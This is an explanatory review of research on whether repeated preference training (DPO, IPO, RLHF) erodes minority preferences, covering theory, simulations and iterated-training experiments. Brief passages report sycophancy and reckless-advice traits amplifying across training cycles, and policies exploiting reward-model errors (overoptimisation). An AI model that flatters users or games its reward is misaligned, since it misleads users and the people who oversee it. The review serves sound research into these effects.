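Chen and colleagues conclude that more on-policy sampling strengthens the collapse, but the case for this is weaker than the case for α and η. Because δ contains 1 − λ, the exponent depends on λ × (1 − λ), which is largest at λ = 0.5 and zero when all comparisons are on-policy. The proof also includes a factor of λ that is not in the update rule, where λ only determines the comparison pool. Without that factor, the same argument gives a stronger bound governed by η/(1 − α), which is the form of their corresponding theorem for DPO. In the two-answer example, λ has no effect.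 A separate single-round theorem does show that skewed sampling can widen the gaps between top answers, but only for certain kinds of preferences.

They also write that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. This is true only at α = 1, when the fixed reference drops out of the recursion. For any smaller α, the starting policy's influence fades, but the fixed reference enters every round and its log-odds count in full in the final result. Even so, the reference would have to favour B extremely heavily to preserve it. At η = 1 and α = 0.9, it would have to favour B as heavily as a single round at β = 0.1 would require.

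### The HelpSteer simulation

To see whether these patterns occur with less tidy preferences, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and converted the difference in scores into the share of people who would prefer the higher-scoring answer. That share was 73% for a one-point lead and 88% for a two-point lead.

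This produced 4,924 tables with a clear order and 118 with cycles. The researchers left out the other tables, about a third of the total, because those tables fitted neither description. They then applied the IPO update 3,000 times to each remaining table, starting from equal probabilities for the four answers.

The results largely followed the theory. In the ordered tables, raising α or η pushed the final entropy toward zero, so almost all the probability went to one answer or a few. In the cyclic tables, higher values produced larger oscillations on average, though their size varied greatly between tables. One cyclic table converged at low settings but kept oscillating at α = 0.45 and ηλ = 8. The same broad patterns appeared in two example tables when estimates from five simulated votes per pair replaced the exact shares.

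The researchers reported the main results in terms of the product ηλ, but they changed only η and kept λ at 0.5. When they varied λ separately, higher values slightly raised the final entropy in the ordered tables for both IPO and DPO. On-policy sampling therefore made these policies a little more diverse, contrary to the simple reading of the collapse theorem.

In the simulation's tables, a 73% preference comes from a one-point difference in a score, not from a group of annotators in which an identifiable 27% prefer the other answer. The cycles come from judging different pairs by different attributes, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often real groups have cyclic preferences. The simulation can show how the update treats a given table of shares, but not whether people with a lasting minority preference lose out.

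It also involves no language model. Each run makes 3,000 exact updates to four probabilities, whereas Llama 3 went through six rounds. The number of rounds matters when change is slow. In the table at the start of this section, a policy with α = 0.9 would still give B about 1.9% of the time after six rounds, roughly 90 times its long-run share.

### A stable mixture can still be lopsided

For any α below 1, the IPO policy stays interior in the long run, meaning that every answer keeps a positive probability. Each round can add at most η to the log-odds between two answers, and earlier additions fade, so the log-odds never move more than η/(1 − α) from those of the fixed reference. B's probability therefore has a lower bound above zero, which meets the definition of long-run preservation.

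As with a single round, that limit can be far too low to help anyone. With DPO at β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and an even reference, B's probability settles at about one in 23 million.

The convergence condition does not prevent this either. If all the compared answers come from a fixed source, λ = 0 and the condition holds for every α below 1, however large η is. IPO with η = 100 and a fixed reference converges in a single round and gives B a probability of about one in 485 million.

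Proportional representation requires much more specific settings. For B to settle at exactly 30% in the Bradley-Terry recursion, the fixed reference's log-odds and the accumulated preference term must add up to 0.85. With an even reference, this happens only when η = 1 − α. At α = 0.9, β would have to be 10, a hundred times the top of the usual range. A reference that already matches the population would not keep B at 30%, because training adds the preference term to the reference's log-odds.

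All these calculations treat the share of people who prefer each answer as known, however rare an answer becomes. Developers have to estimate those shares from a limited number of comparisons. When the model itself writes the answers, a B that appears once in 5,000 outputs may never be compared.

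## How model-written answers limit what annotators can choose

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. A language model usually writes those answers, so people who prefer a rare kind of answer can vote for it only when the model produces it. That kind of answer can therefore become rarer even if developers count every vote equally.

Suppose that a model gives B with probability q and that each annotator sees n answers drawn independently. Then

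chance that a set contains B = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each answer has a 2% chance of being B (q) and each set has four answers (n), about 8% of sets include B. In the other 92%, someone who prefers B has to pick a version of A, and that choice is recorded as a vote for A.

Suppose that 30% of people prefer B and pick it whenever they see it, while everyone else picks A. B then makes up 0.3 × 7.8%, or about 2.3%, of the choices. A model that imitated those choices exactly would produce B 2.3% of the time. If the sets were large enough for everyone to find their favourite, the same procedure would produce B 30% of the time.

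A reward model is less affected, because B does not lose a comparison when it is absent from the set. With unlimited data, the model could learn the 70/30 split however rarely B appeared, but real datasets are limited. If only 5% of people prefer B, then out of 1,000 sets of four answers, only about four would both contain B and be shown to someone who prefers it. If no set contains B, the reward model can only score B by its resemblance to other answers.

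### What 21 models leave out

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared people's preferences with the answers that models usually write. In their example, a user says "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, annotators' choices cannot show which kind they prefer.

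The researchers used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and diversity.

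The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. About 70% of the requests concerned the two dimensions above. A secular-rational or self-expressive choice counted as 1, a traditional or survival-oriented choice as 0, and a balanced choice as 0.5. A participant's score on each dimension was the average of these values.

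People's scores varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels in 80% to 91% of test cases. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

These English answers matched the preference scores of only 41% of people. The researchers counted a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

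The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. This happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. Leaving out these cases made sense because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other options, so including it would have given one side two chances to win. Still, many participants liked the default best even when they had alternatives, so the 41% is not the share of people who would be happy with the models' answers.

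Leaving out those choices also makes each person's scores less reliable. An average American participant would have had only five or six choices left across the two dimensions. With so few, someone who chose at random could easily appear strongly traditional or strongly secular, so some of the variation between people may be noise.

The models' sets of answers are better evidence that annotators' choices are limited. When models wrote four independent answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values.

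But the models could write such answers. Their answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way as in English, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. The 21 models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Asking for answers that differ

If a model can express a view but rarely does, developers can ask it for variety. Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They implement this with a single instruction to write four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

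The effect is visible even in small talk. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked nearly the same question. When the researchers asked the model for answers reflecting diverse values, one treated the chat as a welcome break and another suggested spending five minutes on the task first.

To test whether this variety helps training, the researchers took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, which links people's scores to their personal characteristics. They compared three sources of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, negatively correlated answers from the same model, and PRISM's original answers from 21 models. In each run, GPT-4o chose the answer that best expressed one of the four values, and the researchers trained models on its choices.

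The measure of success was the win rate, which is how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value better than the original model did. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows the results of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Value | One model, independent answers | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
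| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, showing the model ten examples of preferred answers, and a form of reinforcement learning. They conclude that none of the four methods could effectively learn these preferences from PRISM's answers. The failure was partial, with win rates on PRISM's answers ranging from 49% to 65% across all methods and both model sizes tested. Even with answers from 21 models, the training had little to learn from because the models tended to express the same values.

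Majority rule cannot explain this result, because each run had a single simulated annotator with one consistent goal. When two answers expressed a value equally, GPT-4o could call a tie, and the researchers then picked a winner arbitrarily. In sets of similar answers, many labels therefore carried no information about the value.

The reinforcement learning comparison is harder to interpret than the DPO one. Models trained on independent answers tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often gave them a larger β than the models trained on negatively correlated answers. The larger β alone would have held them closer to their starting point. The new sampling method also did worse in one case, where the 8-billion-parameter model was given ten examples of survival-oriented answers and its win rate was 43%, compared with 49% for examples from PRISM.

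The team used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer, and in later turns all four were deliberately varied. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of them.

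Community Alignment also contains 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. This helps with rare preferences, though not enough for very small groups. If annotators were a random sample, a group making up 5% of the population would have at least one member among ten annotators about 40% of the time, and a group making up 2% about 18% of the time. The actual sample was not fully representative, because annotators needed some English and many were highly educated.

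Negatively correlated sampling still depends on which answers a model can write and which it classifies as diverse. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models reflect the preferences of different online communities, instead takes its answer options from comments that people wrote on Reddit. The researchers removed near-duplicates and mixed comments of low, medium and high popularity so that unpopular views could appear among the options.

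A varied set of answers does not guarantee that users will see varied answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that people talking to a chatbot see individual responses, not the whole set it could have produced. If developers collect varied answers but train with a small β, the model may still give nearly everyone A.

### Whether the choice narrows from round to round

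Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied the models at one point in time, so the claim that a model's answers become narrower with each training round is an extrapolation. They also did not test whether preference training caused the narrowness, which could instead come from the text used in initial training.

Whether the loop worsens depends partly on the size of the minority. Take the earlier model that imitates people's choices exactly, and let it write the answers for the next round. While B is rare, each round multiplies its probability by roughly

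number of answers in a set × share of people who prefer B

When annotators see four answers, B becomes rarer if fewer than a quarter of people prefer it. If 5% prefer it, B falls from 2% of answers to 0.4% after one round and 0.08% after two. If 30% prefer it, B rises from 2% and levels off at about 12%. Showing nine answers would lower the threshold from 25% to about 11%.

Chen and colleagues prove that the choice of answers can also widen the learned gaps between them, even with unlimited data. Their main theorem concerns IPO, in which the gap between answers i and j depends on the difference between their win rates. That difference is

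sum over k of μ(k) × [P(i, k) − P(j, k)]

where μ(k) is the share of compared answers that are answer k, and P(i, k) is the share of people who prefer i to k. The bracket is i's advantage over j against opponent k. If this advantage is greatest against popular opponents, comparing more popular answers widens the gap between i and j. The theorem requires three conditions:

- People's preferences follow a single ranking, and the preference between two answers is at least as strong as that between either of them and any answer ranked in between.
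- When sampling shifts toward favoured answers, a lower-ranked answer never gains more of the comparisons than a higher-ranked one.
- For every number m, i's average advantage over j against the top m answers is at least as large as its average advantage against all answers.

For example, suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B, and that 95% prefer either of them to C, a poor answer. A's advantage over B is 0.2 against A or B, and zero against C. If C makes up a third of the compared answers, the average advantage is about 0.13. If the model improves and C's share falls to 3%, the average rises to about 0.19. With η = 10 and a reference model that is equally likely to produce A and B, B's share of the A and B answers combined falls from 21% to 13%, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

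The gap widens because C disappears, and B's rarity does not affect the gap. The theorem therefore describes a different problem from people never seeing B.

Chen and colleagues argue that the third condition is realistic when a few good answers compete above a long tail of poor ones. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences in which good answers score at least 0 and poor ones at most −δ, where δ is more than about 2.1. Any two good answers must differ by at least

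8 × (share of answers that are good + e^(−δ))

If 10 of 10,000 answers are good and δ is 5, this minimum gap is about 0.06, or a split of roughly 51.5% to 48.5%. The condition then holds for every pair of good answers. The good answers can include a rare preference, since an answer that scores three points below the favourite would still win about 5% of comparisons with it.

However, the result for this case does not extend to DPO, because sampling does not affect DPO's optimum when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and every answer has some chance of appearing. For other preferences, the researchers prove only that a small shift toward more even sampling, or toward the lowest-scoring answer, reduces a weighted sum of the gaps, so the gap that matters to a particular minority could still grow.

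### When people adopt the model's views

The calculations above keep people's opinions fixed. If people come to share the views that models express, fewer will choose B even when they see it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn them again, until other beliefs become marginal or disappear.

In their mathematical model, a language model and a group of people all estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement and hears the language model's estimate, which already draws on everyone's earlier estimates. People treat it as independent evidence, so they count their own past opinions twice. The language model then learns from their overconfident estimates before the next step.

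Let m be the weight that the language model gives each person's estimate, and h the weight that each person gives the model's estimate, where 1 means as much as one's own. With N people, the group becomes stuck on a false value if

N × m × h > 1

Otherwise, everyone's estimates converge to the truth. For 100 people, m and h need only be slightly above 0.1 for the group to get stuck. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so larger groups do not necessarily cross the threshold more easily.

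This model is about facts, and everyone in it has equally good evidence. No group in it has a lasting preference for B. The model shows how a feedback loop can make people confident in a false belief, but it applies only by analogy to how a minority taste might disappear.

The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and summarised them for the group. The simulated people then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

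Convergence is less surprising because the instructions set how much each simulated person should trust the expert, for instance "high trust". The expert was given the opinions in its prompt, and no model was trained on them. Real people may also change their opinions less readily than GPT-4.1 Nano does.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted diversity as high when randomly chosen concepts tended to be far apart on the tree. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

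The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. At all three switches they could test, the diversity of users' messages turned downward relative to its previous trend, though results for the latest GPT-3.5 version depended on the measure. Over the whole period, diversity on value-related topics fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

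A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users controlled for differences between individuals. All six measures pointed toward lower diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

People adopting a model's views is only one possible explanation for the drops. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or a new version may have attracted people with different interests. The test assumes that other influences change smoothly over time, so anything else that changed abruptly around a switch could produce the same pattern. Messages can also cover fewer topics without people's opinions becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know what caused the drops and suggest randomised experiments, such as using a browser extension to alter chatbot answers for some users.

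## What experiments with repeated training have found

Experiments that retrain real language models for several rounds support the compounding claim only under some conditions. Compounding is clearest in preference training where each round starts from the previous round's model. When models are trained only to imitate their predecessors' outputs, distinctive traits more often hold steady or fade, although some social biases have grown. None of these experiments includes annotators with a lasting minority preference, so they bear mostly on the fourth and fifth premises.

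### Seven traits passed from model to model

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. For *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, researchers at the University of Chicago fine-tuned a model on a few examples of some trait, then trained each new model on outputs from the one before. They tried seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and emotional tone
- misalignment, in the form of reckless advice
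- hopelessness
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misanthropy

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth or any later cycle was at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait had scored. They chose 15 points to exceed random variation in the scoring.

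In the supervised fine-tuning setting, models answered requests for everyday advice. Each cycle restarted from the initial model, so a trait could carry over from one cycle to the next only through the answers. A few runs amplified a trait, but small changes could reverse the result. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 new answers per cycle. With 26 examples, it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets kept the bliss trait steady, in some runs for 20 cycles.

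The researchers then repeated the runs that had amplified the trait, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. When they kept the original model with the trait, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it again. When they also retrained that model, only one of 170 did.

In the second setting, models wrote free-form documents that continued a neutral opening, and the next model trained on those documents. This imitated, on a small scale, how AI-written text from the web enters later training data. The researchers tested three traits on four models and found amplification in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for pessimism about NVIDIA.

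The third setting used DPO. In each comparison, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users always liked the newer model better. One version continued from the latest weights, and another restarted from the initial model.

| What the next model learned from | Restarting from the initial model | Continuing from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
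| Imitating chat answers | Rare and fragile amplification | Hopelessness amplified in some runs |
| Imitating documents | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs | No clear amplification |
| Preferring the latest model's answers (DPO) | Mostly no amplification | Strong for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, very slight for misalignment |

DPO with continuing weights amplified the trait across a wide range of settings, and in some runs the model came to express it to an extreme degree. In the restarted version, only a constant learning rate combined with a large dataset produced any amplification, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

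Neither carrying weights over nor using a preference signal was therefore enough alone to produce reliable growth. The researchers' explanation is that imitation copies a fixed target and loses a little each time, while continual DPO keeps pushing the model in the same direction, away from the initial model.

However, the two DPO versions differed in their reference models as well as their starting weights. The continuing version used the latest model as its reference (α = 1), while the restarted version used the initial model (α = 0). The results agree with the theory of carried-over references, but they cannot separate the reference's contribution to the growth from that of the starting weights.

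Amplifying a trait often damaged the model's text. One model trained by imitation eventually produced little except repeated emojis, which any developer would notice. Models trained by continual DPO mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. Their word choice also became less predictable as the trait grew, except in the three runs that became incoherent. A developer who monitors only the overall variety of a model's outputs could therefore miss a strong shift in what the model expresses.

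### Why a planted trait is not a minority preference

The DPO results support the fourth premise for developers who keep training the same model against a moving reference. They support it much less for pipelines that restart, such as the one OpenAI describes for its GPT-4o updates.

These results also give little indication of how fast a real minority's preferences would erode, because the simulated users favoured the latest model in every comparison. In the 70/30 example, three in ten comparisons would train the model in the opposite direction. The simulated users' preferences also shifted to match each new model, whereas real users may tire of a trait as it becomes extreme.

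The imitation results are less reassuring for a minority. The researchers welcome a fading trait because they were worried about harmful traits growing. If a few people want the fading behaviour, the same result is a loss, even though no one voted against the behaviour. The traits probably faded because the initial model lacked them and each cycle returned to that model. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, an earlier theoretical paper, compares repeated self-training with the way culture passes between human generations and predicts that a model's existing leanings grow. Under that theory, what happens to B would depend heavily on how the model leaned before the first round.

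Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, came closer to ordinary practice. They ran four complete rounds with a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia as the policy and a much larger reward model as the simulated annotator.

One study examined overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model and scores well without giving better answers. The problem shrank from round to round, especially when each reward model was trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Restarting the policy from the supervised model was robust, but policies that started from later versions often failed to recover from early damage.

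This result is evidence that repeated training can correct errors as well as accumulate them. New comparisons give the reward model data on the current policy's mistakes. But Wolf and colleagues used one simulated annotator with one set of preferences, so every correction moved the policy toward the same target. With a divided population, a reward model could predict the majority's ranking more accurately in every round without benefiting the minority at all.

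### Bias that grows without any votes

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether repeatedly training a model on its own text strengthens gender stereotypes. They first trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote biographies for the next round of training, and the cycle ran five times.

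The model either completed a real biography from its first 30 tokens, which left about half of each text human-written on average, or wrote a new biography after seeing three real examples. For each method, one version of the experiment carried the weights over between rounds and another reset them every round.

To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies. The table shows the typical gap in percentage points, calculated as a root mean square to give larger gaps more weight.

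| Training text and weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed biographies, weights carried over | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| New biographies, weights carried over | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Completed biographies, weights restarted | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| New biographies, weights restarted | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
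| Human-written biographies only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

The gap rose in the first round under all four synthetic conditions but did not rise when the model kept training on human text. This is good evidence that the model's own writing caused the increase. The evidence that the increase compounds over later rounds is weaker. With completed biographies and restarted weights, the gap was about the same in round five as in round one. It grew further, though not steadily, with new biographies and restarted weights, and with completed biographies and carried-over weights.

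With new biographies and carried-over weights, the gap rose and then fell almost to where it began. The fall was probably not a recovery, because the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had dropped from 42% to just under the 25% expected from guessing. A model that recognises professions less well overall may also treat men and women more alike.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness worsens before general ability does. The restarted runs support this, since the gap rose by about five points while MMLU accuracy fell by three to five points. In the human-only control, MMLU accuracy fell by almost eight points but the gap did not rise, so a general decline in ability does not explain the bias.

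The largest changes affected people who were unusual for their profession. In the runs with completed biographies and carried-over weights, the model at first recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and this gap grew to 43 points. Other gaps shrank, including the one for rappers. The model's worsening performance on male nurses, a small group, resembles what critics fear will happen to rare preferences. But the model was identifying professions, which are facts, and the experiment involved no preferences or choices between answers.

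These results also complicate the advice to restart from an earlier model. Restarting mostly stopped planted traits from growing under DPO, but here the bias remained in the training text, and the restarted model learned it again from that text. If a developer goes back to earlier weights but trains them on the previous model's answers, the fourth premise may still hold because of the data.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, found a steadier increase in political slant. They trained models to continue news articles and had a classifier label each continuation as left- or right-leaning. They reduced the share of left-leaning articles in each generation to imitate users who leave a model that serves them badly. The table shows the share of right-leaning continuations on a balanced test set, for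 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that kept its weights between generations.

| Training text | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the previous model | 56% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Real articles | 56% | 57% | 60% | 60% |

Both rows have the same shrinking share of left-leaning articles, so that change accounts for only about four points of the increase. The rest came from training on the model's own text. The slant grew more slowly when the researchers retrained from the base model each time or kept the older data.

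The first training set contained 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones, yet the model already leaned right after training on it, and this lean then grew. A loop of this kind may therefore amplify the model's existing tendency rather than the view that most of the data express. Wang and colleagues also found, in a separate test, that the gap in accuracy between easy and hard maths questions shrank as training went on, so repeated training did not widen every difference between groups.

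### Values set before preference training

The compounding argument begins with annotators' choices, but a model may lose a view before anyone compares its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At each stage, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own in 92% of the cases they checked.

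Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, that probability hardly changed, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 percentage points.

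These shifts reflected the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca expressed support. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. An older model's tendencies can thus pass through training data to a new model from a different developer, even though the new model wasn't built from the old one's weights.

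Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used DPO, PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), and SimPO (a relative of DPO that has no reference model). They describe the resulting changes as minimal to none, and attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differing mostly in style, not in the values they expressed.

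That description is too strong for some of the paper's own figures. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of supporting climate action rose by only 1 point under DPO, but by 20 under PPO and 27 under SimPO. On immigration, the increases were 2, 11 and 18 points. Standard preference training did change values, though usually by less than the largest shifts in supervised training.

To test the effect of compared answers that do disagree about values, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked the same side as preferred in every pair. When the supporting side was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO did not change it. When the opposing side was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because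 the supervised stage had made opposing answers uncommon.

The widened gap therefore made a large difference under DPO, but the immigration figures show no comparable effect for the other two methods. DPO's partial shift also suggests that a later round of comparisons may not fully restore a view that supervised training made rare, even if every vote favours it.

Erosion could therefore begin in supervised fine-tuning, without any majority vote. If the example answers rarely express B, the model will already express B rarely when preference training starts, and annotators will have few chances to choose it. Whether this repeats in later rounds depends on where their examples come from. *Value Drifts* covers only one pass through training, so it cannot show that the loss grows over successive rounds.

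### Similar answers from different models

Mixing in answers from other developers' models might restore what a model has lost, but only if those models have kept it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models often give much the same answers, even to open-ended requests.

Researchers gave models 100 open-ended requests from real users, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on which two models were compared.

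The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. In another case, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Answers to the same request always share a subject, so high similarity alone does not show that something is missing. Jiang and colleagues also studied the models at only one point in time, and they do not determine what caused the uniformity. Repeated preference training could have produced it, but so could shared training data or text copied from other models. On the fifth premise, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that even answers from 21 models tended to express the same values.

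The researchers also collected judgments from 25 people on each item, far more than most preference datasets contain. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well on the answers these people disagreed about most.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have followed an identified minority of annotators through three or more rounds of preference training. Among the closest experiments, Wolf and colleagues ran enough rounds but simulated only one annotator. The Chicago researchers tracked specific traits, but their experiment included no disagreement. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) describes three rounds of DPO on synthetic speech, each with 200 new human comparisons and a new reference model, but it reports only overall listener preference and pronunciation errors.

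Researchers running the missing study would have to identify the minority before training starts. They could show people pairs of answers on matters of taste and value, repeat some pairs in a different order weeks later, and pick out those who consistently choose B. If 5% of people hold the preference, finding 50 of them means screening about 1,000. The researchers could then fix the minority's share of the labels at 5% in every round. At that share, only about 10 of 200 comparisons would come from the minority, so a study of rare preferences needs much larger rounds than the speech experiment used.

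The starting weights and the reference model should vary separately, which gives four versions of the experiment:

| | Fixed reference | Reference replaced each round |
|---|---|---|
| Weights restarted | Nothing carries over except data | Only the reference and data carry over |
| Weights carried over | Only the weights and data carry over | Everything carries over |

Researchers could then run each version twice, once with only the newest comparisons and once with all comparisons so far. *DIVE* (2025), a method for repeated self-improvement, similarly pools earlier answers because its developers expect losses of diversity to accumulate. A further control should train a model once on the same total number of comparisons, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of more training for the effect of repetition.

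The update strength must also be chosen carefully, because a small β can remove almost all of B before the later rounds. In the 70/30 example with β = 1 and an even starting model, three rounds would leave B at 30% with a fixed reference and about 7% with a reference replaced each round. An experiment could easily detect that difference with a few thousand sampled answers per round, provided they covered many prompts.

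Three rounds may still be too few. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained groups of models on the groups' combined outputs. A single model predicted text best over the first two or three iterations, but a group of four did best over ten, so an experiment that stopped early would have wrongly favoured the single model. Separate training runs also matter, because many of the Chicago team's amplified runs failed to repeat.

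In every round, researchers would record how often the model gives B unprompted, whether it can still write a good B on request, and how the original minority rates its answers. They should report the minority's results both on their own and relative to the majority's, because a group's results can improve while it falls further behind. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models picked a group's most common answer to survey-style questions, before and after one stage of DPO. Models matched every group more often after DPO, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew.

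People's preferences may also drift toward the model's answers during the study, as they do in Wei and colleagues' theory. Researchers could detect this by comparing these people with a second group that starts with the same preference but never sees the model's answers between tests.

A cheaper version could replace the people with two fixed reward models, one for the majority and one for the minority, and randomly choose which model gives each label, with probability proportional to its group's size. This needs only a small change to Wolf and colleagues' procedure. It would show whether training erodes a preference that is fixed by design, but not whether real annotators' preferences are that stable.

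## Reward models that represent disagreement

Researchers have tried four main replacements for a reward model's single score: a mean with a variance, a distribution over possible scores, an ensemble of scoring functions, and a separate reward for each group of people. All four weaken the argument's second premise, that the reward model reduces disagreement to one number. Whether they help a minority depends on how developers use the extra information when training the policy.

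### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in the 2023 paper that also contains the Borda theorem. Their reward models predict a spread of scores for each answer, representing how much the score varies with information the model is not given, such as who is judging. The spread comes from disagreement, not a shortage of data, so collecting more comparisons does not eliminate it.

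One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve. When an annotator chooses a over b, the training loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In the 70/30 example, the best fit makes the fraction inside Φ about 0.52. If σ is 1 for both answers, A's mean is then 0.74 higher than B's.

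The categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Its loss is

−log(P(a scores higher than b) + ½ × P(the scores are equal))

with the two scores drawn independently. Suppose that answer a scores 1 half of the time and 5 the other half, while b always scores 3. Each wins half of their comparisons. Against a third answer that always scores 4, however, a still wins half of the time and b never wins. Comparisons with other answers can therefore reveal something about an answer's spread.

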